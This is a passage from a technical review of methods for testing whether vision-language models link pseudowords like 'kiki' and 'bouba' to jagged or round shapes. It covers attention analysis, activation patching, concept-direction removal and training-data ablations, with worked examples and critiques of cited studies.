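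The depth also varies between models. *Through the LENS* (2026) finds that image and text representations merge gradually and late in LLaVA, while in Qwen3-VL they merge early, separate partly and then merge again. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) identifies, in each of ten models, a layer at which the image begins to change the activations substantially. Since there is no standard layer to test, a researcher should calculate *D* at every layer, or choose one using real adjectives before looking at any pseudowords.

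An association depends on the combination of word and drawing, so visual information at a text token is not enough on its own. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) applies partial information decomposition to each layer. This method separates the information about the answer that the image and the text each provide from the information that only the two together provide. In a balanced bouba-kiki test, knowing the word alone or the drawing alone does not help to predict whether a pair matches. All the information about the match is therefore in the combination, which makes the joint component the natural counterpart of *D*.

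### Visual information that goes unused

Real models can behave like the invented one that loses its association by the last layer. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 197 pairs of pictures in which an edit changed the correct count, for example by giving an ostrich a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the original pictures, but gave the same answer for the edited versions of 131 of them.

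For each pair, the researchers calculated how much the edit shifted the model's preference from the familiar count to the new one, using both a probe at each layer and the model's output. This measure has the same form as the interaction contrast, with two numbers in place of the two names. Up to layer 23, a larger shift inside the model predicted only a slightly larger shift in the output. From layer 24 onwards, the relationship was about seven times as strong. In 49.8% of the cases where the 3-billion-parameter model gave the familiar count, a probe at some middle layer had assigned the correct count a probability above 50%. The figure for the 7-billion-parameter model was 62.5%.

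Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, studied questions about colour, material and shape in more than 6,000 photographs. They applied the logit lens to the image tokens of the relevant object and checked whether the correct attribute ranked above the alternatives. A classifier then combined the results from all layers to decide whether the information was present. By this measure, it was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's. The classifier can succeed by using misleading cues, so they also calculated conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. These bounds rest on an assumption about how the classifier behaves when the relevant evidence becomes easier or harder to see.

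Both studies concern questions with correct answers, whereas a VLM that fails to call a drawing "kitaki" has not made an error. It could represent the spikes perfectly and still have no reason to connect them with the name. Still, the findings show why a null result in the answers should prompt a search of the middle layers. Zhou and colleagues also blurred pictures in steps until the outlines were indistinguishable. On one benchmark about half of the answers never changed, and more than 90% of these were correct. The same blurring could serve as a control here, because if *D* remains positive after it, the outlines cannot be the only source of *D*.

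### LEX-ICON

The most detailed study of sound symbolism inside a language model uses no images. Jeong and colleagues, who presented it at the AAAI conference in 2026, compiled the LEX-ICON dataset. It combines the 2,930 constructed words described earlier with 8,052 real words, such as "boom" and "whizz", from English, French, Japanese and Korean. The labels cover up to 25 pairs of opposites, including sharp-round and harsh-mellow. Four language models labelled the real words from dictionary definitions, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all four agreed.

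The attention shares described earlier come from running the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni on this dataset. For a speech sound *p*, the share for "sharp", which they call the attention fraction, is

*F*(*p*, sharp) = *A*(sharp, *p*) / [*A*(sharp, *p*) + *A*(round, *p*)],

where *A*(sharp, *p*) is the total attention that the tokens of "sharp" give to the tokens of *p*. They averaged the result over both orders of the adjectives, because earlier tokens tend to attract more attention. A value above 0.50 for the expected adjective counts as sound symbolism.

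The table groups the layer averages for constructed words into quarters of the model:

| Layers | Phonetic text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 0.512 | 0.497 |
| 7–13 | 0.531 | 0.509 |
| 14–20 | 0.521 | 0.506 |
| 21–27 | 0.527 | 0.510 |

All 28 layers were above 0.50 for phonetic text, as were 22 for audio. Real words had lower averages, 0.507 for phonetic text and 0.501 for audio. The rise towards the late layers that Jeong and colleagues emphasise is uneven. The last quarter of the layers is higher than the first, but for phonetic text the second quarter is highest, so the evidence for a specifically late process is weak.

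The 0.50 threshold is also unreliable. For every speech sound, "mellow" received a larger fraction than "harsh" (at least 0.65 with phonetic text), and "nonsolid" received a larger fraction than "solid". This is probably because the calculation adds up the attention from all of an adjective's tokens, which favours adjectives with more tokens. The expected adjective was "nonsolid" for 788 constructed words and "solid" for only 105, so the average for that pair could rise to about 0.6 even if the speech sounds had no influence.

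Comparing speech sounds within each word removes most of this advantage, much as the interaction contrast removes lexical bias. With phonetic text, "harsh" had a fraction of 0.337 for /k/ and 0.267 for /m/, while "sharp" had 0.543 for /k/ and 0.486 for /m/. Both words had a higher fraction for /k/, as expected, although both fractions for "harsh" were below 0.50. Including only correctly answered trials may still have inflated these differences.

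At most, LEX-ICON shows that a model links speech sounds or phonetic symbols to adjectives, which is the first step of a text-mediated association. It cannot show that "sharp" leads the model to a jagged drawing, or that the model has any direct link between word form and image. The result may not apply to ordinary spelling, which the VLM experiments used but the attention analysis left out. On the sharp-round question, Qwen2.5-Omni chose the expected adjective for 73.1% of constructed words in phonetic text, but only 58.4% in audio and 53.7% in ordinary spelling.

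A researcher could run the same analysis with two drawings in place of the adjectives, putting a round and a jagged drawing before the pseudoword and measuring how much attention its tokens give to each. Drawings of equal size have the same number of image tokens, so neither would have the advantage that "mellow" had, and swapping their order would control for position.

### Whether attention explains the answer

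Jeong and colleagues treat the attention fractions as evidence about how the model links sound and meaning, but researchers dispute whether attention weights can explain a model's output.

The case for examining attention is that it is the only way information moves between tokens in these models. If the answer depends on the drawing, some chain of attention must connect the two. Changing attention can also change answers. When Veikherman and colleagues increased attention to the relevant object, they corrected errors twice as often where their probe had found the information as where it had not. Zhou and colleagues used activation patching to trace the sharpest late change in Qwen2.5-VL-3B to the attention step of a single layer.

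The case against is that a weight specifies how much of a token's content to add, but not what that content does. At position *q*, an attention unit outputs

*o*(*q*) = Σₖ α(*q*, *k*) *x*(*k*),

where α(*q*, *k*) is the weight on token *k* and *x*(*k*) is the content it passes on. Suppose a model gives "sharp" a weight of 0.52 and "round" a weight of 0.48, but the content from "sharp" supports its answer by 0.5 and the content from "round" supports the opposite answer by 1.0. Their contributions are 0.26 and 0.48, so the adjective with less attention has more influence. Different weights can also produce the same output when the tokens pass on similar content, and later layers can cancel what an earlier one added. And since the last token of "kitaki" can represent the whole word, attention to it need not be attention to its final letters.

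Attention can also result from a decision instead of causing it, which is why analysing only correct answers is a problem for LEX-ICON. Veikherman and colleagues compared their probe with alternatives, including attention, and found attention less accurate at detecting whether visual information was present.

These arguments concern different claims. The experiments that change attention show that some connections affect the answer, but they do not justify treating a fraction of 0.52 as the reason for that answer. For a pseudoword, a researcher could multiply each weight by the content it passes on and measure how far the product moves the answer towards "yes". A stronger test would stop the tokens after the image from attending to the image tokens, one layer at a time, and recalculate *D*. If *D* stays the same, the association does not depend on that attention at that layer, however high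 the weights are.

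## Changing activations and training data to test for cause

A probe can find information about sharpness or roundness in a model even if the model never uses it. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher has to change either an activation during a run or the model's training data, and see whether the interaction contrast *D* changes too.

### Readable information that goes unused

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, showed that the activations a probe reads best aren't always the ones that affect a model's answer. They trained a small Vision Transformer to count black squares and rectangles. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from a patch containing an object with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's activation with the one from an image with a different count didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much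 less accurate, but the same replacement could change the answer from 1 to 2. They tested 20 pairs of images on this one model.

A probe can read information that nothing later in the model uses. CLIP takes its sentence embedding from the end marker, so the last layer's output for "kitaki" cannot affect the score, however well a probe does on it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) deleted properties from language models' activations and similarly found that a probe's success in reading a property did not predict whether the model relied on it.

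### Patching the word

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another input. For a model such as LLaVA, with the yes-minus-no score from the previous section, the procedure is:

1. Run "Is this a kiki?" with the round drawing and save the activations.
2. Run "Is this a bouba?" with the same drawing, but at one layer replace the activation at the word's last token with the saved one. Let the rest of the model run normally.
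3. Record how much the score for "bouba" changes, δ(round).
4. Repeat with the jagged drawing to get δ(jagged).
5. Repeat for other layers and tokens.

After the patch, the interaction contrast is *D* + δ(round) − δ(jagged), so the share of it that the patch has moved is

[δ(jagged) − δ(round)] / *D*.

Replacing the whole word would give a share of 1. A share of 0 means that the patch moved none of the association.

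Suppose "kiki" scores 1.0 with the round drawing and 1.6 with the jagged one. The table gives invented scores for "bouba" before and after two patches:

| Patch | "Bouba", round | "Bouba", jagged | Preference for "bouba", round | Preference for "bouba", jagged | *D* | Share moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | – |
| Layer 8 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0% |
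| Layer 16 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 80% |

The patch at layer 8 lowers the score by 1.2 for both drawings, so it transfers a lexical bias without changing the association. The patch at layer 16 lowers the score by 0.4 for the round drawing and raises it by 0.4 for the jagged one, so it transfers most of the association. Counting changed answers would suggest the opposite, because the patch at layer 8 makes "kiki" the winner for the jagged drawing, while the patch at layer 16 doesn't change the winner for either drawing.

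Real patches will usually change both the lexical bias and the association. If the scores change by −1.6 and −0.8, the average of −1.2 is the change in lexical bias, and the difference again gives a share of 80%. The two changes can therefore reveal an association even when they have the same sign.

As in the behavioural tests, the scores should be log-odds or logits (the model's raw scores for each token), not probabilities. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that, in a test of factual recall, a ratio expressing the importance of one token position was 4.33 with probabilities but only 1.22 with logit differences.

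The calculation is simpler for CLIP, where a patch in the text encoder changes the sentence embedding by the same vector Δ*u* for every picture. This gives δ(*i*) = Δ*u* · *v*(*i*), so a researcher can run the patch once and score the result against hundreds of drawings. *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (2024) defines interventions of this kind for CLIP, with image-text similarity as the output.

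Patching in the other direction, from "bouba" into "kiki", is also worthwhile because the two directions can give different results. Suppose either half of "kitaki" is enough to make it match jagged drawings. Replacing one half with part of a round-type word changes little, because the other half still works, so each half looks unimportant. But copying one half into a round-type word does produce the preference. If the match requires both halves, replacing one removes the preference, and copying only one into a round-type word doesn't produce it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains this as the difference between testing whether an activation is necessary and testing whether it is sufficient.

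### Patching the picture

The same method works with the word held constant. The researcher copies the activations of the image tokens from a run on the jagged drawing into a run on the round drawing. In the example, a complete replacement would lower the score for "bouba" by 0.4 and raise the score for "kiki" by 0.6, which accounts for the whole *D* of 1.0. A patch that lowered both scores by 0.5 would reflect only a general preference for round drawings.

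Patching the image tokens, the word's tokens and the final token separately shows where the shape information is at each layer. If patching the image tokens moves all of *D* at layer 10 but none at layer 20, and patching the word's last token does the reverse, the information has moved from the image tokens to the word's last token between those layers. Matched drawings help because corresponding image patches cover the same part of the outline.

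The patching method depends on the model's design. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that Llama 3.2 receives visual information through dedicated cross-attention layers, while LLaVA converts it into tokens. A study of Llama 3.2 would therefore have to patch what those layers receive.

### Removing the sharp-round direction

Patching can show that an activation matters without showing whether the model uses the meaning of "sharp". To test for a text-mediated association, a researcher can delete the direction that separates adjectives for sharp shapes from adjectives for round ones and recalculate *D*.

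Let *ĝ* be the difference between the average embeddings of the jagged and round adjectives, rescaled to length 1. Mean projection removes a vector's component along it:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *ĝ*) *ĝ*.

Applied to CLIP's sentence embeddings, with no rescaling afterwards, this changes the interaction contrast to

*D*′ = *D* − [(*u*(bouba) − *u*(kiki)) · *ĝ*] × [*ĝ* · (*v*(round) − *v*(jagged))].

Suppose *D* is 0.02, the difference between the words has a component of −0.10 along *ĝ*, and the difference between the drawings has a component of −0.12 along *ĝ*. The product of the two components is 0.012, so *D*′ is 0.02 − 0.012 = 0.008, and 60% of the association depended on *ĝ*.

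If *D* remains after the removal, that is evidence that this particular direction does not mediate the effect, provided the removal worked. Real adjectives can test this. Pairs such as "spiky" and "smooth" should lose most of their contrast, including pairs that the researcher did not use to build the direction, while "red" and "blue" should still match coloured pictures. If "spiky" still matches jagged drawings, the removal did not work, and the remaining pseudoword effect is not evidence against mediation. If the colour words also stop matching their pictures, the removal has caused general damage.

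Removing a random direction is a standard control, but a weak one. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, with differences of the size used earlier (0.40 between the words and 0.28 between the drawings), it typically changes a *D* of 0.02 by about half a percent. Removing almost any meaningful direction will change *D* more, so directions between other groups of adjectives, such as cheap and expensive, are a stricter control.

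If *D* disappears, the result is ambiguous. In CLIP's final embedding, every association with shape has to lie along the difference between the drawings' embeddings, whatever its origin. If *ĝ* pointed exactly that way, removing it would necessarily reduce *D* to zero, even if the model had learned the link directly from letter patterns in captions. Removing the direction from the pseudoword's tokens in earlier layers avoids this problem. But later layers may then recompute the sharpness from the letters, so the researcher should also try removing a newly fitted direction at every later layer.

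More elaborate methods exist. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a classifier, deletes the direction it uses, and repeats until no linear classifier works. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that INLP also introduces random changes, whereas mean projection and LEACE are more targeted. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that removes a property while changing the embeddings as little as possible:

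*r*(*h*) = *h* − Σ^(1/2) *P* Σ^(−1/2) (*h* − μ).

Here μ is the average embedding and Σ describes how the dimensions vary together. The formula rescales the embeddings so that every direction has the same variance, uses *P* to pick out the direction that separates the two classes, subtracts it and undoes the rescaling. If Σ has no inverse, the formula uses a pseudoinverse. Afterwards, both classes have the same average, and no linear classifier can do better on the fitted data than one that ignores the embedding. This guarantee does not cover new words or nonlinear classifiers, and a VLM's layers are nonlinear. Σ is very hard to estimate with only 20 adjectives and 1,024 dimensions, so mean projection is probably the better choice for lists of that size.

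He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when two yes-or-no properties are correlated, erasing one across a whole dataset either destroys the linear signal for the other or leaves the erased property readable among items that share the other. After they applied LEACE to four vision models' embeddings of celebrity photographs, the erased property remained detectable among photographs that shared the correlated one.

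Sharp meanings and jagged-type letters may be correlated in the same way, as they are in "spiky". Erasing the meaning could then also erase information about the letters, so the pseudoword effect could disappear even if it didn't depend on meaning. Erasure could also leave the meaning readable among words with similar letters, in which case an effect that does depend on meaning could survive. He and colleagues solve this by removing the difference within each group separately. For adjectives, this would mean grouping words by their balance of jagged-type and round-type letters, which requires a much longer list than the usual 20.

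### What causal studies of VLMs have found

No published study appears to have used patching or direction removal to test sound symbolism in a VLM. Jeong and colleagues examined attention but did not change it. Causal studies of other tasks give some idea of where to intervene.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten VLMs on pictures of objects in unexpected colours, such as a blue banana. Probes read the colour from early layers about equally well whether the model answered "blue" or "yellow". The researchers then patched activations from a run with a yellow banana into a run with the blue one, using 100 pictures for each of nine models. Patching every token changed the answer from the visible colour to the usual one in 60% to 84% of cases. Patching only the last token changed it in 0% to 1% of cases, and patching only the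 text tokens changed it in 0% to 2%.

The 60% to 84% figure would be about the same at any layer, because replacing every token's activation at one layer makes all later computation match the yellow-banana run, at least up to the first token of the answer. Patching separate groups of tokens is more informative. Patching only the image tokens preserved 97% or more of the effect in seven models, 81% in InternVL2 and 70% in Qwen2-VL, so most of the colour information that determined the answer was still in the image tokens at the tested layers.

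Other tasks use other routes. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, gave Qwen3-VL-4B pairs of pictures that required different answers to the same question. They copied the activations of the question's tokens from one run to the other at every layer, so that those tokens carried information about one picture while the image tokens carried information about the other. The table shows how often the answer followed the question's tokens:

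| Task | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Relative position of two objects | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Position of one object in the picture | 0.0% | 89.9% |

Salazar and colleagues call the route through the question's tokens "text-mediated". This route is different from a text-mediated association, because information can pass through the tokens of "kitaki" without the model using a real word such as "sharp".

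The prompt also affected the route. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the question's tokens became important even for naming objects. A model may therefore use different routes for "Is this a kitaki?" and "Is this a kitaki or a bodubo?", so the causal test should use the same prompt that produced the behavioural result it is meant to explain.

In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) tested CLIP on 100 examples. They added noise to a picture, restored one patch's activation at one layer, and measured how much of the original similarity score returned. The correlation between a patch's influence and its overlap with the described object was only 0.062. This supports the earlier doubt about requiring Grad-CAM maps to fall on spikes and curves.

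Their overlap measure exaggerates the mismatch, though. It divides the area shared by the patch and the object's bounding box by the total area they cover, so a patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. Their main example, a patch that restored 72% of the score with an overlap of 0.049, could therefore lie entirely inside the object's box. Several other influential patches had no overlap, which is better evidence of a mismatch.

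Suppressing the attention heads that carry information about printed text in CLIP's image encoder could help test the letter-shape explanation. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes how to find and suppress these heads, which are parallel units within an attention layer. The explanation would gain support if *D* fell after this while "spiky" and "smooth" still matched the drawings. The version that suppresses the heads on every input suits this test better than the one that acts only when it detects unusual activity, because drawings without text might never trigger the second version. Even if *D* persisted, letter shapes could still have influenced training through ordinary features for curves and corners.

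### How a causal test can mislead

Patches can push activations outside their normal range and make the model behave in ways it otherwise never would. Setting activations to zero is especially risky (*reward-lens*, 2026). Adding noise is also unreliable because the result depends on the amount and type. When Kumar S and colleagues changed the type of corruption, the average influence of the most important patch in Qwen2.5 rose from 0.54 to 0.80. Swapping activations between two pseudowords or two matched drawings keeps them closer to normal. When removing a direction in a middle layer, setting the component to its average value is safer than setting it to zero.

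Even an exchange can damage the model, and damage can look like a causal effect. For example, if a patch halves every difference between scores, *D* falls from 1.0 to 0.5, and the patch seems to have moved half the association. To detect this, a researcher can copy activations between words of the same type, such as from "modamo" into "bodubo". This should leave *D* roughly unchanged, so any large drop indicates damage.

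Thube (2025), in *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, used a related control in CLIP. Thube found that activations patched in from a matching example raised similarity to the correct text more than activations from a random one. The rise was about 0.05 to 0.07 at the components where patching had the most effect. The study needs replication because it also attributes the largest effects in LLaVA-1.5 to cross-attention layers, which that model does not have.

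Backup pathways cause the opposite error. When a researcher disables one route, another may take over, so the disabled route looks unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on language models in which backups restored about 70% of the lost effect. Compensation was almost complete in Qwen3-VL, which normally relied on the image tokens to name objects. When Salazar and colleagues stopped the final token from attending to the image tokens, accuracy did not fall. They also replaced the picture with noise and restored only the question's tokens from the original run. The model still correctly named every coloured shape and 81.9% of the objects in photographs.

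An association that survives the removal of the sharp-round direction might still depend on that direction in normal use. Patching between two intact runs is better for identifying the route the model normally uses, while blocking and removal test whether the association can persist without that route. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of these methods, also treats them as tests of different things.

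Patches are misaligned when the two words have different numbers of tokens. If "bouba" has three tokens and "kiki" has two, the position of the last "bouba" token holds the next part of the prompt in the "kiki" run. The reward-lens software cuts the longer input to the length of the shorter one, which prevents an error but does not align the ends of the words. Copying from the last token of one word to the last token of the other is better, but the activations also contain information about position. Word pairs with equal token counts avoid both problems.

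The adjectives used to build a direction determine what removing it deletes. Alper and Averbuch-Elor's adjectives describe more than outline, so removing their direction deletes more than roundness. It could also leave behind forms of sharpness that none of the adjectives describes. Building separate directions for outline, surface and size would show which of them matters, and repeating the test with random halves of a longer list of adjectives would show how much the result depends on particular words. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) cites several studies in which removal also deleted information that the task required.

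### Testing where the association was learned

Changing activations can show how a trained model produces an association, but not where the model learned it. To find that out, researchers have to compare models that were trained differently.

| Design | What it can test | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a language model before and after image training | Whether the link between word form and adjectives existed before the model received pictures | Low if the developers released both versions |
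| Freeze one side during training | Whether what the frozen side already knew is enough | Moderate, or low if only the connector is trained |
| Retrain on altered captions | Whether particular words in captions cause the association | High, since each condition needs its own training runs |
| Compare existing models trained on different data | Whether the association follows the captions | Low, but the models usually differ in other ways |

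A language model cannot process a drawing before image training, so a comparison of the model before and after that training has to use descriptions such as "a shape with smooth curves" and "a shape with sharp points". Let *T* be the interaction contrast with these descriptions in place of the drawings. If *T* is 0.5 both before and after image training, and the trained model has a positive *D*, the training may only have connected pictures to a link that already existed. If *T* rises from 0 to 0.5, the link is new, but it could have come from the wording of the captions. Training a copy of the model on the same captions without the pictures would show whether the captions alone can produce the link.

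This design is practical because training a language model to accept pictures takes far less computation than training it from nothing. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) reports training times on four H100 graphics processors. After this training, pictures and equivalent captions produced much more similar information in the models' middle layers, so a link learned from text could plausibly extend to pictures. *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?* (2025) usefully varies the design by taking a billion-parameter language model at several points in its text-only training and training each version on images. If the association comes from text, versions with more text training should tend to have a larger *D*.

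Freezing both the vision model and the language model and training only the connector gives a cleaner test. The training then cannot change how the language model processes "kitaki" when it appears alone, so a positive *D* must rely on something the language model had already learned. The vision model should be one trained without captions, such as DINOv2, because CLIP's image encoder was trained with them.

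The opposite design freezes DINOv2 and trains a new text encoder from random weights on captioned images, so the encoder learns only from the captions and their images. A positive *D* would show that captioned images are enough to produce the association, but the link could still be indirect, because captions also contain words like "sharp".

A researcher could separate direct links from text mediation by deleting every caption that contains a shape adjective and retraining the model. Language researchers already use this method to study grammar. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes it as comparing otherwise identical models, one trained on the full text and one on text without the relevant constructions. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) removed only 0.22% of the sentences in a training collection for one construction and 0.067% for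 another, then checked a sample by hand.

However, filters can miss evidence. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes an experiment that added invented words to training text. Models learned a grammatical pattern when the text demonstrated it directly with those words, but not when the evidence was indirect. Models that succeed after filtering may therefore have learned from examples the filter missed. If a retrained model still matches the shape adjective "sharp" to jagged drawings, enough evidence has survived to teach the link. If it no longer does, but *D* remains positive for pseudowords, the association does not need that adjective. A control model should be trained with the same number of randomly chosen captions removed.

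Reversing the association requires more care, because swapping "k" with "b", "t" with "m" and so on in every caption would only relabel the letters. A model trained from scratch, with a tokenizer built from the altered captions, would treat each word as the original model treats its swapped counterpart, so *D* would reverse under every explanation based on the captions.

It would be more informative to change only the names of things, giving round things jagged-type names and jagged things round-type names, while leaving "round" and "sharp" unchanged. For example, "balloon" might become "takkeet". If *D* reversed, the model must have learned the association from the names of things. If *D* stayed the same, it probably depends on adjectives or other words. Training a text-only model on the same captions would show whether the pictures were necessary.

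Four conditions (original captions, no shape adjectives, random deletions and respelled nouns), each with three random starting points, would require 12 training runs. At full scale, each run would be as large as CLIP's original training. Smaller models take less compute to train but may not have the association. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) tested a small language model under five filtering conditions and found that it had learned something about the form of a rare construction but nothing about its meaning. A pilot should therefore confirm that a small VLM trained on the original captions has a positive *D* before the other conditions are run.

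Comparing existing models takes much less computation than training new ones. Iida and Funakura's Japanese replication also changed model size, so a researcher could make a better comparison by using models with the same architecture but different captions, and by predicting the results in advance. The researcher could calculate how often each consonant appears in the names of round and jagged things in each set of captions, then test whether these figures predict the consonant's contribution to *D* in the model trained on those captions. With 12 consonants per model, this provides more evidence than a single overall score. If the models confirmed a prediction that /p/ favours round drawings in Japanese but jagged ones in English, the result would be hard to explain by differences in model size.
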